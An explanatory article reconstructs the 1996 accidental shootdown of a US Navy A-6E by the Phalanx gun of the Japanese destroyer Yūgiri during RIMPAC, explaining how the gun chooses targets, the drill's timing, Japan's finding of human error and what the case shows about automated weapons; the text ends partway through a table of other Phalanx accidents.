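# The 1996 shootdown of a US Navy A-6E by the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri's Phalanx gun

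## What happened on 4 June 1996?

On 4 June 1996, during a naval exercise in the central Pacific, a gun on the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri shot down the US Navy A-6E Intruder that was towing its practice target. Both airmen ejected, and a boat from the Yūgiri picked them up within minutes.

The gun was a Phalanx, a radar-guided 20 mm close-in weapon system (CIWS) that can detect, track and fire at incoming missiles and aircraft by itself. Japanese officials at first suspected a mechanical fault, but by October an official investigation had blamed errors by the ship's gunnery officer and its captain, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996).

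Most of the known details come from newspaper stories from that first week. Many of those stories drew on the same Associated Press and Reuters reports, so when two papers agree, they are often repeating the same source.

### The exercise and the drill

The exercise was RIMPAC (Rim of the Pacific), which the US Navy hosts in the waters around Hawaii. It began in 1971 and has run roughly every two years since. Japan Ministry of Defense (2026) counted the 2026 exercise as the thirtieth, and the twenty-fourth with Japanese ships. Asked why Japan keeps taking part, the head of its navy cited sea areas and firing ranges with few restrictions and good systems for scoring crews' performance, both of which a crew needs to practise with live ammunition.

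The United States, Japan, Australia, Canada, Chile and South Korea took part in the 1996 exercise. The manoeuvres began on 22 May and involved 44 ships, 250 aircraft and 30,000 people, according to The Seattle Times' *Japanese Navy Shoots Down U.S. Military Jet By Mistake*. Planners split the fleets into teams for mock warfare, one defending Hawaii and the other trying to capture it. Japan, which had joined in 1980, sent eight warships, a supply ship and a submarine, with some 1,900 sailors.

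One of the eight was the Yūgiri (spelled "Yuugiri" in many newspapers), which was 450 feet long and had a crew of about 200 and two Phalanx guns, one on each side. Phalanx is designed to stop anti-ship missiles such as the Exocet, according to The Spokesman-Review's *War-Game Accident Downs Plane*. A month after the accident, The Christian Science Monitor's *From a 'Blue Water' to a 'Brown Water' Navy* still cited the British destroyer Sheffield, lost in the Falklands War, and the American frigate Stark, which Iraq had attacked, as examples of the damage missiles can do to ships.

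A crew has very little time to stop a missile of that kind. They can set a Phalanx to fire two seconds after detecting a target, and the gun fires nearly 3,000 rounds a minute, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996).

Crews practise by shooting at a dummy that a tow aircraft pulls on a long cable, which gives them a flying target with nobody in it. The dummy is a hollow body made of material that reflects radar well, and an aircraft typically tows it as much as three miles behind, The Seattle Times reported. The one used on 4 June was about two metres long and 18 centimetres across, according to Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 57173* (2009), an entry in a user-edited accident database that carries a warning about its unofficial sources.

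The fullest description of the drill itself is much later. In a retrospective from June 2021, The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*, the journalist Thomas Newdick described it as a test of how fast the Yūgiri could respond to a threat from the air. The crew had to do things in a fixed order:

1. Identify the tow aircraft as it came over.
2. Find the towed target behind it.
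3. Engage the towed target with live ammunition.

The tow aircraft reaches the ship before the target does. US officials said the target was about 2.5 miles behind the Intruder, though a Japanese official gave a much shorter cable length. At the aircraft's reported speed of 340 knots, a 2.5-mile gap puts the target about 23 seconds behind. The crew must hold fire during that time on a large, clear contact flying straight at them, then shoot quickly at the small one that follows.

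The Japanese destroyer Hiei and the American destroyer Fife were also practising with their Phalanx guns near the Yūgiri that day, according to Aviation Safety Network.

### The shootdown

The A-6E Intruder was a two-seat attack bomber that flew from aircraft carriers, though the Virginian-Pilot headline wrongly called it a "fighter". The type had been in service since 1963 and was months from retirement. The War Zone noted that people did not associate it with towing targets.

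The A-6E belonged to Attack Squadron 115 (VA-115), the "Eagles", aboard the carrier USS Independence. The carrier operated out of Japan, and the squadron's shore base was Atsugi, near Tokyo. The pilot was Lieutenant Commander William Royster of Kansas City, Missouri, and the bombardier-navigator was Lieutenant Keith Douglas of Birmingham, Alabama. Aviation Safety Network gives Atsugi as the departure point, but The Virginian-Pilot reported that the aircraft launched from the Independence, which is far more plausible for a target-towing flight in mid-ocean.

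The weather was fine, with visibility of about 20 kilometres, so haze or cloud cannot explain the shootdown. The Intruder approached from the ship's left at about 700 feet and 340 knots, towing the target. The War Zone and Aviation Safety Network both give these figures, but their accounts are so similar that they may well share a source. No newspaper story from the first week after the shootdown gives different figures.

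Then the Phalanx on the ship's left side opened fire and hit the aircraft. The rounds reportedly struck only the middle of the fuselage, which probably saved the two men in the cockpit. The engines caught fire, the hydraulics failed, and the Intruder began to spin out of control, but Royster and Douglas had time to eject. Their aircraft came down in the sea on the ship's right, so it must have crossed the Yūgiri's path first.

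The Yūgiri rescued both men with a motor launch that reached them within minutes, and a helicopter then carried them to the Independence. Royster needed surgery for cuts to his face; Douglas had superficial abrasions and returned to duty. "They're in very good shape," Commander Keith Arterburn of the US Pacific Fleet told reporters at Pearl Harbor, The Virginian-Pilot reported. His colleague Captain Steve Clawson called the accident "unique and unfortunate" but not a tragedy, since both men had come back in good condition, according to The Spokesman-Review.

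### The place and the date

Two details of this story often come out wrong.

The accident happened far out in the Pacific, although several reports put it "off Hawaii", perhaps because RIMPAC is associated with Pearl Harbor. Japanese officials put the Yūgiri 1,550 miles west of Hawaii, according to The Seattle Times. The Midway Islands, the nearest familiar landmark, lay some 730 miles to the northeast. The Virginian-Pilot put the distance from Hawaii at 1,600 miles, and Aviation Safety Network puts it at 1,541. The small differences probably come from rounding or from measuring to different islands.

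Some accounts date the shootdown to Monday 3 June and others to Tuesday 4 June. Both dates are correct, depending on the time zone. The Virginian-Pilot gave the time in Hawaii and Washington, The Spokesman-Review gave it for the US West Coast, and The War Zone gave the ship's local time. The time in Tokyo can be calculated from these.

| Where the clock was | Local date and time |
|---|---|
| Hawaii | Monday 3 June, 7:15 p.m. |
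| US West Coast | Monday 3 June, 10:15 p.m. |
| Washington | Tuesday 4 June, 1:15 a.m. |
| Tokyo | Tuesday 4 June, 2:15 p.m. |
| Aboard the Yūgiri | Tuesday 4 June, about 4:15 p.m. |

The ship was just west of the International Date Line, where the date is a day ahead of Hawaii's, and some accounts give the wrong day as a result. The Irish Times' *US accepts Japanese apology for downing navy jet* combined the ship's hour with Hawaii's day and put the shootdown at 4:15 p.m. local time "on Monday", a day too early. Aviation Safety Network makes the same mistake in the heading of its entry but gives the correct day, Tuesday, in the text. The better date is 4 June because it was the date on board, in Tokyo and in Washington.

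### Apologies, and an awkward history

Japan apologised at once. Military and diplomatic officials conveyed their regrets in Hawaii and Tokyo, and Kazuya Natsukawa, the head of the Maritime Self-Defense Force (Japan's navy), announced an investigation. Japanese officers also contacted Admiral Ronald Zlatoper, the commander of the US Pacific Fleet, who said he was "most appreciative", The Irish Times reported. On 6 June a Japanese vice admiral, Yasuki Sugiyama, went to the base at Atsugi and apologised in person to the pilot's wife, Carol Royster, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Pilot's Wife Gets Japanese Apology*.

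Live firing stopped, though reports differ on who stopped it. The Seattle Times attributed the decision to Japan's Defense Agency, now the Ministry of Defense. The Virginian-Pilot reported that American and Japanese officials jointly suspended live firing for the duration of the investigation. The rest of RIMPAC was expected to continue.

The US military called the shooting an accident and planned no protest. "This is not something to get mad about," said Lieutenant Jeff Davis, a Pacific Fleet spokesman, who also joked about the Intruder's approaching retirement: "They went out with a bang." President Bill Clinton received a written report, and his spokesman Mike McCurry said the president accepted Japan's "gracious expression of regret". "They're okay," Clinton called out to the press as he left for New Jersey.

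All this was easier because the news about the crew was good and neither government wanted a quarrel that spring. On 17 April, less than seven weeks before the accident, Clinton and Prime Minister Ryutaro Hashimoto had signed a joint security declaration in Tokyo. Japan agreed in it to review what it would do if a conflict in "areas surrounding Japan" drew in US troops. According to The Irish Times, Japan had until then maintained that any involvement in such a conflict would breach its constitution, which allowed only defensive military action. The Pacific Fleet praised RIMPAC as a good way for the two forces to learn to work together.

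The accident could have caused controversy in Japan. It reminded the public that Japanese warships were firing live ammunition far out in the Pacific, and the downing of an American plane in the direction of Hawaii could also remind people of Pearl Harbor. "The Japanese pacifists will have a field day with this," an unnamed Pentagon official predicted in The Virginian-Pilot, but no protests had surfaced when the paper went to press. A Japanese military spokesman defended the exercises as consistent with both the constitution and the alliance with the United States, and Japanese experts saw no reason for the country to stop taking part.

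The Japanese military had had a similar accident only months before. On 22 November 1995, a Japanese F-15 fighter shot down another Japanese F-15 during air combat training over the Sea of Japan. A Sidewinder, a short-range air-to-air missile, launched by accident and hit the second aircraft in the tail. The pilot ejected and a fishing boat picked him up, according to the user-edited entry at Aviation Safety Network (2021). Like the loss of the Intruder, this was a case of friendly fire, a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces. Both accidents happened during training, and everyone survived. But the F-15 accident involved a different service and a missile rather than an automated gun.

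A Japanese navy official told reporters that the Yūgiri was the first Japanese ship to have such an accident in sixteen years of RIMPAC. Public interest had faded by early July, when The Christian Science Monitor wrote of a "short-lived spotlight" and used the accident mainly to open an article about how many aircraft carriers the United States could afford.

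## How does a Phalanx gun pick its target, and what is left to the crew?

A Phalanx picks its targets by how they move, as measured by its own two radars. The crew decide in advance whether the gun may fire by itself, and they can call it off. Against aircraft and missiles, they do not normally choose the target, even when a sailor fires the gun.

The Phalanx is meant to stop missiles that have already got past the ship's other defences, so its gun, radars and computer all sit on one six-ton mount. It needs little from the ship beyond power, cooling water, course information and a place for the control console, according to Naval Gazing, a naval history blog. Sailors can therefore fit one to almost any vessel, and damage elsewhere in the ship need not put it out of action. But the system also receives little information from the ship, so it operates without whatever the officers on board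 know about an approaching aircraft.

### One engagement, step by step

The search radar sweeps the area around the ship. Waves, rain and coastline return echoes that are often far stronger than a small missile's. Rzemien and Roulette, of the Johns Hopkins laboratory that advised the US Navy on the gun's radar, described in *Coherent Data Collection Efforts in Support of Phalanx* (1997) how such a radar tells these echoes apart. The radar compares the phase of the echoes, the point each returning wave has reached in its cycle. Echoes from land, sea and rain keep a fairly constant phase, while the phase of an approaching object's echo shifts. Echo strength is a much poorer guide, because an aircraft's echo can vary more than a hundredfold when the aircraft turns only a few degrees.

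The computer now has the contact's distance, direction, speed, heading and height, and it tests whether they indicate a threat. If they do, the mount turns to face the contact. The earliest version turns at 100 degrees a second, according to *Description for Phalanx* on the naval reference site NavWeaps, so even a half-turn takes less than two seconds.

The track radar then takes over. It covers a much smaller patch of sky than the search radar but measures far more precisely, and it follows the target until the computer calculates that the chance of a hit is high enough. The gun then fires on its own in automatic mode, but in manual mode the system only recommends firing and the operator must act.

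The rounds are solid metal darts about half an inch thick. The track radar follows both the rounds and the target, and the computer works out how closely the rounds will pass and shifts the aim to bring that distance to zero. Engineers call this closed-loop spotting, and Naval Gazing cites an estimate that it makes the gun about ten times as lethal. It corrects only errors of aim, so if the radar is following the wrong object, it makes the gun more accurate against that object.

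Finally the computer assesses whether it has destroyed the target and stops firing.

The exact distances at which all this happens are secret. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*, a fact sheet from the 1990s, has only the word "classified" under range. Published figures differ a good deal:

| Step | Widely repeated figures | Naval Gazing | NavWeaps, for Block 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
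| Search radar finds or ranks contacts | – | 6,000 yards (5.5 km) | 10,000 yards (9.1 km) |
| Track radar takes over | about 8 km | 4,600 yards (4.2 km) | – |
| Gun fires or "engages" | about 2 km | 2,000 yards (1.8 km) | 4,000 yards (3.6 km) |

The 4,000-yard figure for Block 1, the second version of the gun, is probably the range at which the gun commits to a target, since NavWeaps also gives a maximum effective range of just 1,625 yards. The sources broadly agree that the gun starts firing when the target is about 2 km from the ship.

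### The tests a contact must pass

US Navy fact sheets list "threat evaluation" among the gun's functions without explaining it. The usual public description, which is plausible but lacks an official source, has three tests:

- **Is the contact approaching?** The computer discards anything that is moving away from the ship.
- **Could it hit the ship?** If the contact is not heading straight for the ship, the computer works out from its course and speed whether it could still turn and do so.
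- **Is its speed within the limits?** The gun ignores contacts that are too slow or too fast. The operator can adjust both limits, within the range that the system allows.

The speed test has the best independent support. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark’s Failure to Detect Missile* reported that industry sources told the Associated Press in 1987 that a crew could program the gun to look only for "something moving at the speed of a rocket". But the test depends on an accurate speed measurement, and according to Naval Gazing, the first version of the radar was prone to misread a helicopter's spinning blades and measure the whole helicopter as approaching much faster than it was.

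These limits, together with the distances and angles the gun can cover, make up its engagement envelope, the region of range, direction, height and speed within which it will engage a contact.

None of the three tests checks whether an aircraft is friendly. Friendly military aircraft can identify themselves by replying to a radio query, a system called identification friend or foe (IFF), but Phalanx does not use IFF data, according to Naval Gazing. A friendly jet that flies towards the ship at a suitable speed therefore passes the tests just as an enemy jet would. This risk may be tolerable in battle, because friendly pilots have good reason to stay away from a ship under missile attack, but target practice deliberately brings a friendly aircraft close to the gun.

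The ship's other systems could not make up for this in the early versions. NavWeaps reports that neither the original gun nor Block 1 was integrated with a ship's self-defence system. The Federation of American Scientists' reference page, *MK 15 Phalanx Close-In Weapons System (CIWS)*, also describes a gun that engages "without assistance from other shipboard systems".

### Why the machine has the last seconds

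An Exocet missile flies at about 600 miles an hour, or 268 metres a second, which leaves little time. Using Naval Gazing's distances, it is about 20 seconds from the ship when the search radar finds it and 16 seconds away when the track radar takes over. When the gun opens fire at 1,830 metres, the missile is 6.8 seconds away (1,830 ÷ 268).

The gun cannot use all of that. A missile that breaks up very close to the ship can still shower it with debris and burning fuel, so the original specification set a safety margin of 230 yards, which an Exocet crosses in less than a second. That leaves about six seconds of useful fire, or 300 rounds at 3,000 rounds a minute. The first rounds take more than a second to reach the missile and meet it roughly 1,600 yards out, close to the limit of the gun's effective range.

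If an operator takes two seconds to notice a recommendation to fire and act on it, the missile comes 540 metres closer and a third of the firing time is gone. Against a missile twice as fast, the same delay would use up two thirds. According to a US Navy article, Kunstmann (2025), in *Close-in Weapons Systems*, the Navy designed the system this way for the same reason. It wanted "automated responses that exceed human reaction times".

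### What people decide

Because the last stage of an engagement is so fast, the crew have to make most of their decisions beforehand, and the most important is the choice of mode. The U.S. Navy's *Fire Controlman, Volume 2* (2000), a training course for the sailors who look after such systems, describes two main modes. In automatic mode the computer picks the threat, engages it and assesses the result on its own. In manual mode the operator fires the gun, but only after the computer has identified a threat and recommended firing. Sailors control the gun from a panel near the mount or from another in the combat information centre, the room where the crew follow what is happening around the ship.

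Manual mode therefore lets the operator veto a target that the computer has already selected. To use the veto well, the operator needs information that the gun lacks, such as whether the contact is a friendly aircraft. The early guns had no camera, so this information had to come from the ship's other radars, a lookout, or radio contact with the pilot.

The American frigate Stark shows why a captain might not want automatic mode. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the ship with two missiles in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. Her captain, Glenn Brindel, told reporters that he normally kept the Phalanx in manual because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile (*No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*, Los Angeles Times). A 1987 commentary in the same paper defended him, arguing that using automatic mode would have been a dereliction of duty in a region full of friendly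 aircraft.

The industry sources mentioned the speed setting to dispute Brindel's reasoning. Their argument holds for slow aircraft, but a fighter can fly as fast as an Exocet, so no speed limit will separate the two.

Brindel also said that the crew were switching the gun from manual to automatic when the first missile struck. The Navy's investigation, released in declassified form (U.S. Navy, 2018), found that the gun was in stand-by, not even in manual mode, during the entire attack. Its operator had left for the toilet about twenty minutes before the first missile hit. Brindel's account of that night is therefore unreliable, though his remarks are still good evidence of how a captain weighed the two modes.

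People also decide when the gun may fire. Under the rules in force in the Gulf, Brindel could fire on an aircraft only if it showed hostile intent. On the Yūgiri, the gunnery officer allowed the gun to shoot by giving the order to fire.

A captain may also have to turn the ship to bring a gun to bear, because a Phalanx turns only about 150 degrees to either side and has a blind sector behind it. The investigators noted that the Stark never made such a turn.

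Lastly, the operator can stop an engagement with a manual override, which is most useful before the first shot. The early guns fired either continuously or in bursts of 60 or 100 rounds, and at 3,000 rounds a minute a burst of 100 lasts two seconds. An operator who notices a mistake only when the gun starts firing has very little time to prevent a hit.

### The Yūgiri's version, and the later camera

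General Dynamics, the original manufacturer, and its successors have improved the gun in stages called blocks. The years below are when the US Navy first installed each version. They come from the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), except for Block 1A, which Naval Gazing dates to the mid-1990s.

| Version | First installed | Rounds a minute | Main change in finding and following targets |
|---|---|---|---|
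| Block 0 | 1980 | 3,000 | Original version, mostly for low-flying targets |
| Block 1 | 1988 | 3,000, later also 4,500 | Search radar also covers steeply diving targets |
| Block 1A | mid-1990s | 4,500 | Faster computer for targets that manoeuvre; first links to the ship's combat systems |
| Block 1B | 1999 | 3,000 or 4,500 | Infrared camera for the operator |

The best clue to which version of the Phalanx the Yūgiri carried is the rate of fire. Davis, the Pacific Fleet spokesman, said the gun had been firing 3,000 rounds a minute. According to The War Zone, that was the maximum for the Block 0 and Block 1 versions, but NavWeaps describes a later form of Block 1 that could fire at either 3,000 or 4,500. Davis may also have been quoting the standard figure for the type.

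The ship's age is weak evidence that her guns were Block 0. She was launched in September 1987, and the US Department of Defense says the faster-firing guns were produced from 1988 onwards. However, she entered service in February 1989, and Japan could have upgraded her guns in the seven years before the accident. The version makes little difference to what the gun could recognise, because neither Block 0 nor Block 1 used IFF or had a camera.

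The camera came with Block 1B, three years after the accident. It forms an image from heat, so the operator can look at a contact by day or night, and a video tracker helps keep the gun on the target. The Navy added the camera mainly to deal with small boats, helicopters and slow aircraft, which the radar-guided gun handled badly. The War Zone pointed out that the camera also lets an operator see whether an aircraft is friendly.

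The camera helps only if somebody has time to look. A U.S. Navy fact sheet online in 2004 describes a "man-in-the-loop" system for boats, helicopters and small aircraft, but automatic engagement for anti-ship missiles and other aircraft. According to Naval Gazing, even while an operator is using the camera to fire at a boat, the search radar keeps scanning for missiles, and the gun is ready to shoot them down automatically.

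## Why did the gun hit the aircraft and not the target?

The ship's crew most likely allowed the gun to fire too early, while the Intruder was still flying towards the ship and the target was miles behind the aircraft. Japan's Defense Agency reached a similar conclusion in October 1996, blaming the gunnery officer for ordering the gun to fire before confirming where the aircraft was. No public source explains how the gun's radar came to follow the aircraft, or whether a safeguard should have prevented the shot.

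### The timing of the drill

A towed target follows its tow aircraft along the same path at the same speed, so the distance between them converts directly into time. The Intruder's reported speed of 340 knots is about 175 metres a second. Aviation Safety Network puts the target 5.5 to 6 km behind, so it would have passed the ship about half a minute after the aircraft:

- 5,500 m ÷ 175 m/s = 31 seconds
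- 6,000 m ÷ 175 m/s = 34 seconds

According to published figures, a Phalanx opens fire at about 2 km, a distance the Intruder covers in 11 seconds. Throughout that time the aircraft is the nearest approaching contact, while the target is still at least 5.5 km away, well out of range. If the gun is free to fire then, it will fire at the aircraft.

Once the aircraft has passed the ship, the danger to it falls sharply because the gun's computer discards contacts that are moving away. The target takes another 20 to 23 seconds to come within 2 km, and the order to fire should come during that time. The crew then have about 11 seconds to hit the target before it also passes the ship.

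The airmen's safety therefore depended on the crew holding fire until the aircraft had passed. An order to fire given a few seconds too early could bring it down.

These figures are for an Intruder flying straight over the ship and a gun that opens fire at 2 km. If the gun opened fire at 4,000 yards, the figure published for the Block 1 version, the aircraft would be at risk for 21 seconds rather than 11, and the safe pause would be nearly 10 seconds shorter.

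### How far back was the target?

The reported distances differ by a factor of about sixty. The table repeats the calculation for each, again assuming that the gun opens fire at 2 km.

| Reported distance behind the aircraft | Source | Target passes the ship after | Safe pause before the target is in range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 to 6 km | Aviation Safety Network | 31 to 34 seconds | 20 to 23 seconds |
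| 2.5 miles (4.0 km) | US officials, in The War Zone | 23 seconds | 12 seconds |
| At least 2 miles (3.2 km) | The Virginian-Pilot | at least 18 seconds | at least 7 seconds |
| 100 metres | A Japanese official, in The War Zone | 0.6 seconds | none |

The three long distances are closer than they seem. Sailors and airmen often use nautical miles, which are 15% longer than ordinary miles. If the reported miles were nautical, the American figure would be 4.6 km, and the three miles that The Seattle Times gave as the usual upper limit for towing would be 5.6 km, which is within Aviation Safety Network's range. Aviation Safety Network's figure may therefore describe a standard cable rather than the one used that day.

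The figure of 100 metres came from Toshinori Yanagiya, the senior defence official in charge of military training. The Seattle Times printed it as 100 yards and The War Zone as 100 metres, but both are probably based on a single statement Yanagiya made to Reuters.

Yanagiya's figure for the cable length is very hard to believe. With a cable that short, the target would come into range when the jet was still 1.9 km from the ship and flying straight at the gun. If both were at 700 feet, rounds aimed at the target would pass only about ten metres below the airmen. The drill would also make no sense, because the crew were meant to identify the jet first and then look for the target, and they would have had half a second between the two. Yanagiya may have misspoken, or the figure may have been mistranslated.

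The length of the tow cable determines what kind of mistake could have caused the accident. A small aiming error would have been enough with a 100-metre cable. But if the cable was two miles or longer, the aircraft would have been at least 1.2 km past the ship by the time the target came within 2 km, and a gun firing at the target would have been pointing the other way. In that case, poor aim cannot explain the hit, and the gun must have been following the aircraft itself.

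### A fault in the gun?

Japanese officials first said that mechanical trouble in the gun may have caused the accident. The Seattle Times attributed this explanation to Tensuke Kobayashi, a navy official, and The Virginian-Pilot reported that Yanagiya suggested the same at a news conference in Tokyo.

Neither man is reported to have named a failed part, and both spoke very soon after the mid-ocean accident. In a more cautious statement, the US Pacific Fleet said the aircraft had been "damaged inadvertently" by gunfire but gave no cause, according to The Irish Times.

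The damage is evidence against a fault in the gun's aim. The rounds reportedly struck only the middle of the fuselage, and a gun with faulty aim would be unlikely to hit only that part of a jet moving at 175 metres a second. The track radar, the computer and the mount all seem to have worked well but aimed the gun at the wrong object. A fault elsewhere is still possible, for instance in a switch or setting that should have stopped the gun from firing.

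The Virginian-Pilot also carried a more specific claim from unnamed defence officials in Japan, who said that the gun's programming should have made it unable to shoot down the plane, but that something had gone wrong. The paper reported that these officials disliked the idea that their forces could not tell a friendly warplane from a target far behind it. They therefore had a motive to prefer a technical explanation, although that does not make the claim false.

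It is difficult to see what this programming could have been. A Phalanx judges contacts by their movement, and an aircraft and its towed target move almost identically:

- **Speed:** the two fly at the same speed, so a limit that excluded the Intruder would have excluded the target as well.
- **Direction:** both approach from the same side, so blocking off part of the sky would not have separated them either.
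- **Echo strength:** a jet normally returns a stronger echo than a two-metre dummy, but echo strength is a poor guide, especially when the dummy is made to reflect radar well.

The clear difference between the Intruder and the target it was towing was that the Intruder arrived first, so a safeguard would have had to stop the gun from firing until the aircraft had passed. The officials may have meant a hold of this kind. But if a crew member had to release the hold, releasing it too soon would have had the same effect as ordering fire too soon.

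### Two accounts of how the radar locked on

In the simpler account, the gun's radar followed the Intruder from the start. The War Zone describes the accident this way, saying the crew got the aircraft in their sights instead of the target. No radar recording that could confirm this is public, but the account fits the timing well. The aircraft came into range well before the target and met the gun's usual criteria for a threat, so no other failure was needed once the gun was free to fire.

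In the other account, the radar first locked on to the target, and the track then moved up the tow cable to the aircraft. Popular accounts of the accident often mention this possibility but give no evidence for it. The June 1996 reports in The Seattle Times, The Virginian-Pilot and The Irish Times contain nothing like it.

The timing also makes it unlikely that the radar found the target, lost it and then switched to the aircraft. The gun engages only approaching contacts, so all of this would have had to happen before the aircraft passed the ship. Whether there was time depends on the distance at which the track radar takes over, and published figures for this distance range from 4.2 km to about 8 km.

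If the radar takes over at 4.2 km and the target is 2.5 miles (4.02 km) behind the aircraft, the aircraft is less than 200 metres from passing the ship when the radar picks up the target. The track then has about one second to move from the target to the aircraft. If the target is 5.5 km behind, the aircraft has already passed the ship by then.

A takeover distance of 8 km leaves more time, because the Intruder would still be 2 to 4 km from the ship, depending on the cable length. But the gun would have had to lock onto a small, distant contact instead of a large one much closer to the ship, and the track would have had to shift several kilometres to reach the aircraft. Both are possible, but neither would have been necessary if the gun had locked onto the aircraft from the start.

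### The Defense Agency's finding

The agency released its conclusions in Tokyo on 23 October 1996, nearly five months after the accident. The best available source for them is a short item in The Virginian-Pilot the next day. It ran to 23 lines on an inside page, whereas the paper's main story in June had started on the front page and run to 91. It quotes no document and relies on a spokesman, Commander Katsuhiro Otsuki of the Maritime Self-Defense Force, who described two errors:

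1. The gunnery officer ordered the gun to fire without first making contact with the aircraft to confirm where it was.
2. The captain did not notice the gunnery officer's mistake.

"Contact" here more naturally means a radio call to the airmen, but it could also mean finding the aircraft by radar or by eye. Either way, the officer left out a check that would have shown whether the Intruder had passed.

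Visibility was 20 km, which should have made that check easy. A jet at 340 knots takes almost two minutes to cover that distance, although a lookout would struggle to spot one head-on from that far away.

According to another version of the finding, which has since spread widely, the gunnery officer gave the order before the Intruder had left the gun's engagement envelope. That is very probably true, since the gun could hardly have shot down an aircraft outside it. In the newspaper item, however, Otsuki described a check that the officer had failed to make and, as far as the item shows, did not give the aircraft's position at the time of the order.

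Otsuki also said both officers would soon be disciplined, but the agency had not yet decided how. No known report gives the outcome, and The Virginian-Pilot named neither officer.

### What the finding leaves unexplained

The finding explains why the gun was free to fire. If the gunnery officer had waited until the Intruder was safely past, the gun should not have fired at it, whatever its radar was following, so the early order was probably a necessary cause of the accident. But the order does not account for the gun being aimed at the aircraft, and the published summary contains nothing about how that happened.

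The account does not specify whether the gun was in automatic or manual mode. In automatic mode, the officer's early order would have been the only human mistake needed to cause the hit. In manual mode, an operator must also have fired the gun, either without noticing which contact it was following or because they believed the gunnery officer had checked.

Otsuki faulted only the gunnery officer and the captain, not the gun's operator. This is only weak evidence that the gun was in automatic mode, because investigators might well have excused an operator who was obeying a direct order.

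The exact moment of the order is also missing, and it matters for judging the captain. If the Intruder was already within 2 km, the gun could have fired about two seconds later, leaving the captain almost no chance to intervene. If the aircraft was still 5.5 km away, the captain had some 20 seconds to notice the mistake and stop the gun.

The summary also doesn't address the officials' earlier claim about programming. Perhaps the gun had no such safeguard, the crew had switched it off or set it wrongly, or the safeguard failed. The investigators may have settled this and also ruled out a mechanical fault, but the newspaper item mentions neither question.

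A fuller record probably exists. The War Zone reported that the defence secretaries of both countries launched enquiries, so there may be both American and Japanese reports, but no public copy of either has turned up. A brief search in Japanese found no mention of the accident in parliamentary records or the 1997 defence white paper, though a longer search might find one.

Some accounts that use the "engagement envelope" wording cite a Pentagon briefing, but the link to its transcript no longer works. The Department of Defense's *Background Briefings Transcripts* (1996), an archived index, does list news briefings on 4 and 6 June, and another Department of Defense index (1996) lists one on 24 October, the day after the announcement in Tokyo.

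The accident would have been an obvious subject for the June briefings, because the Pentagon was about to receive General Shigeru Sugiyama, the chairman of Japan's Joint Staff Council. A notice of his welcoming ceremony is dated 5 June. But the indexes list only the dates of the briefings, and the transcripts have not been found.

Aviation Safety Network cites another possible source, the 4–10 June 1997 issue of *Flight International*. If that date is correct, the issue came out more than seven months after the Japanese finding and could contain details that the newspapers lacked.

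## What does the case show about automated weapons?

The Yūgiri shootdown shows that a small mistake can bring down a friendly aircraft when an automated gun is ready to fire. In this case, an order given a few seconds too early was probably enough to cause the shootdown. The case is much weaker evidence on whether machines or people are more likely to make such mistakes, because the public record does not show whether the gun fired by itself or a sailor fired it.

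### Is a Phalanx an autonomous weapon?

The US Department of Defense and the International Committee of the Red Cross both define an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and engage targets without human intervention. Phalanx meets this definition, according to the defence website War on the Rocks, although critics of "killer robots" mostly object to other systems.

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) classifies weapon systems by how much control a person has over an attack. A semi-autonomous system waits for a person's approval before it attacks, a supervised autonomous system attacks unless a person stops it, and a fully autonomous system attacks without anyone being able to step in. A Phalanx is therefore semi-autonomous in manual mode and supervised in automatic mode. By 2016, at least 30 countries had defensive systems with a supervised mode.

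The Yūgiri accident involved an autonomous weapon in this stricter sense only if the gun was in automatic mode. If it was in manual mode, a sailor made the older, more familiar mistake of approving the wrong target.

A human supervisor could have done little once the gun had started firing, because the first rounds would have reached an aircraft 2 km away in about two seconds. Scharre makes the same point about self-driving cars, arguing that handing the wheel to an inattentive driver at motorway speed gives only "the illusion of control".

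### Who cites the case, and for what?

The accident appears mostly in popular military writing. National Security Journal includes it in an account of the gun's record, and The War Zone published a full article about it in 2021.

Two substantial studies of military accidents, Scharre's and the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024), do not discuss the Yūgiri shootdown. Ding traced accidents to the way armed forces buy and develop software. Both studies rely heavily on the case of the American Patriot missile system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq and killed three airmen. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* also starts from Patriot.

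Ding left out accidents outside the United States for practical reasons, including access to archives and interviewees. That choice is understandable, since Patriot was the subject of official inquiries and engineers were willing to talk about it, while the best source for the Yūgiri finding is a short newspaper item.

One scholarly work, *The Guilty (Silicon) Mind* (Walker-Munro and Assaad, 2022), does cite the case, but changes it greatly. The paper asks who bears legal blame when people and machines make decisions together, and a footnote gives the Yūgiri accident as the basis for one of its imagined scenarios. In that scenario, a destroyer's automated defences judge an approaching aircraft harmless, but the captain thinks it is about to attack and shoots at it. The aircraft turns out to be an allied fighter. Walker-Munro and Assaad conclude that human bias overrode the machine's correct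 assessment.

The real accident was nearly the reverse. The crew had every reason to know that the approaching aircraft was friendly, because it was towing their target. The gun had no means of identifying it as harmless, and an approaching jet met its usual criteria for a threat. The footnote says "adapted", and scholars are free to alter a case to make a hypothetical one, but the scenario is not evidence of what happened on the Yūgiri.

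The Yūgiri case resembles the loss of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, when the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Ding recounts that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending.

A short search found no other academic work that cites the Yūgiri case, but the search was too limited to show how rare such citations are. In a January public radio report (American Homefront Project, 2025), an analyst named Wills described the Vincennes shootdown as the last accidental one before December 2024. That leaves out the Yūgiri and Patriot cases, though Wills may have meant only American warships.

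Retellings can also wrongly blame the machine by relying on news from the first week, in June 1996, when Japanese officials still suspected mechanical trouble. The War Zone avoids this by reporting both the early suspicion and the later finding.

### Other accidents with the same gun

Phalanx guns had harmed friendly forces before. The table separates what the gun selected from what people had set or done. It includes the American frigate Stark, whose gun never fired.

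| Ship and date | What the gun selected | What people had set or done | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antrim, February 1983 | A target drone, correctly | Arranged live firing at a drone close to the ship | Debris hit the ship and killed a civilian instructor |
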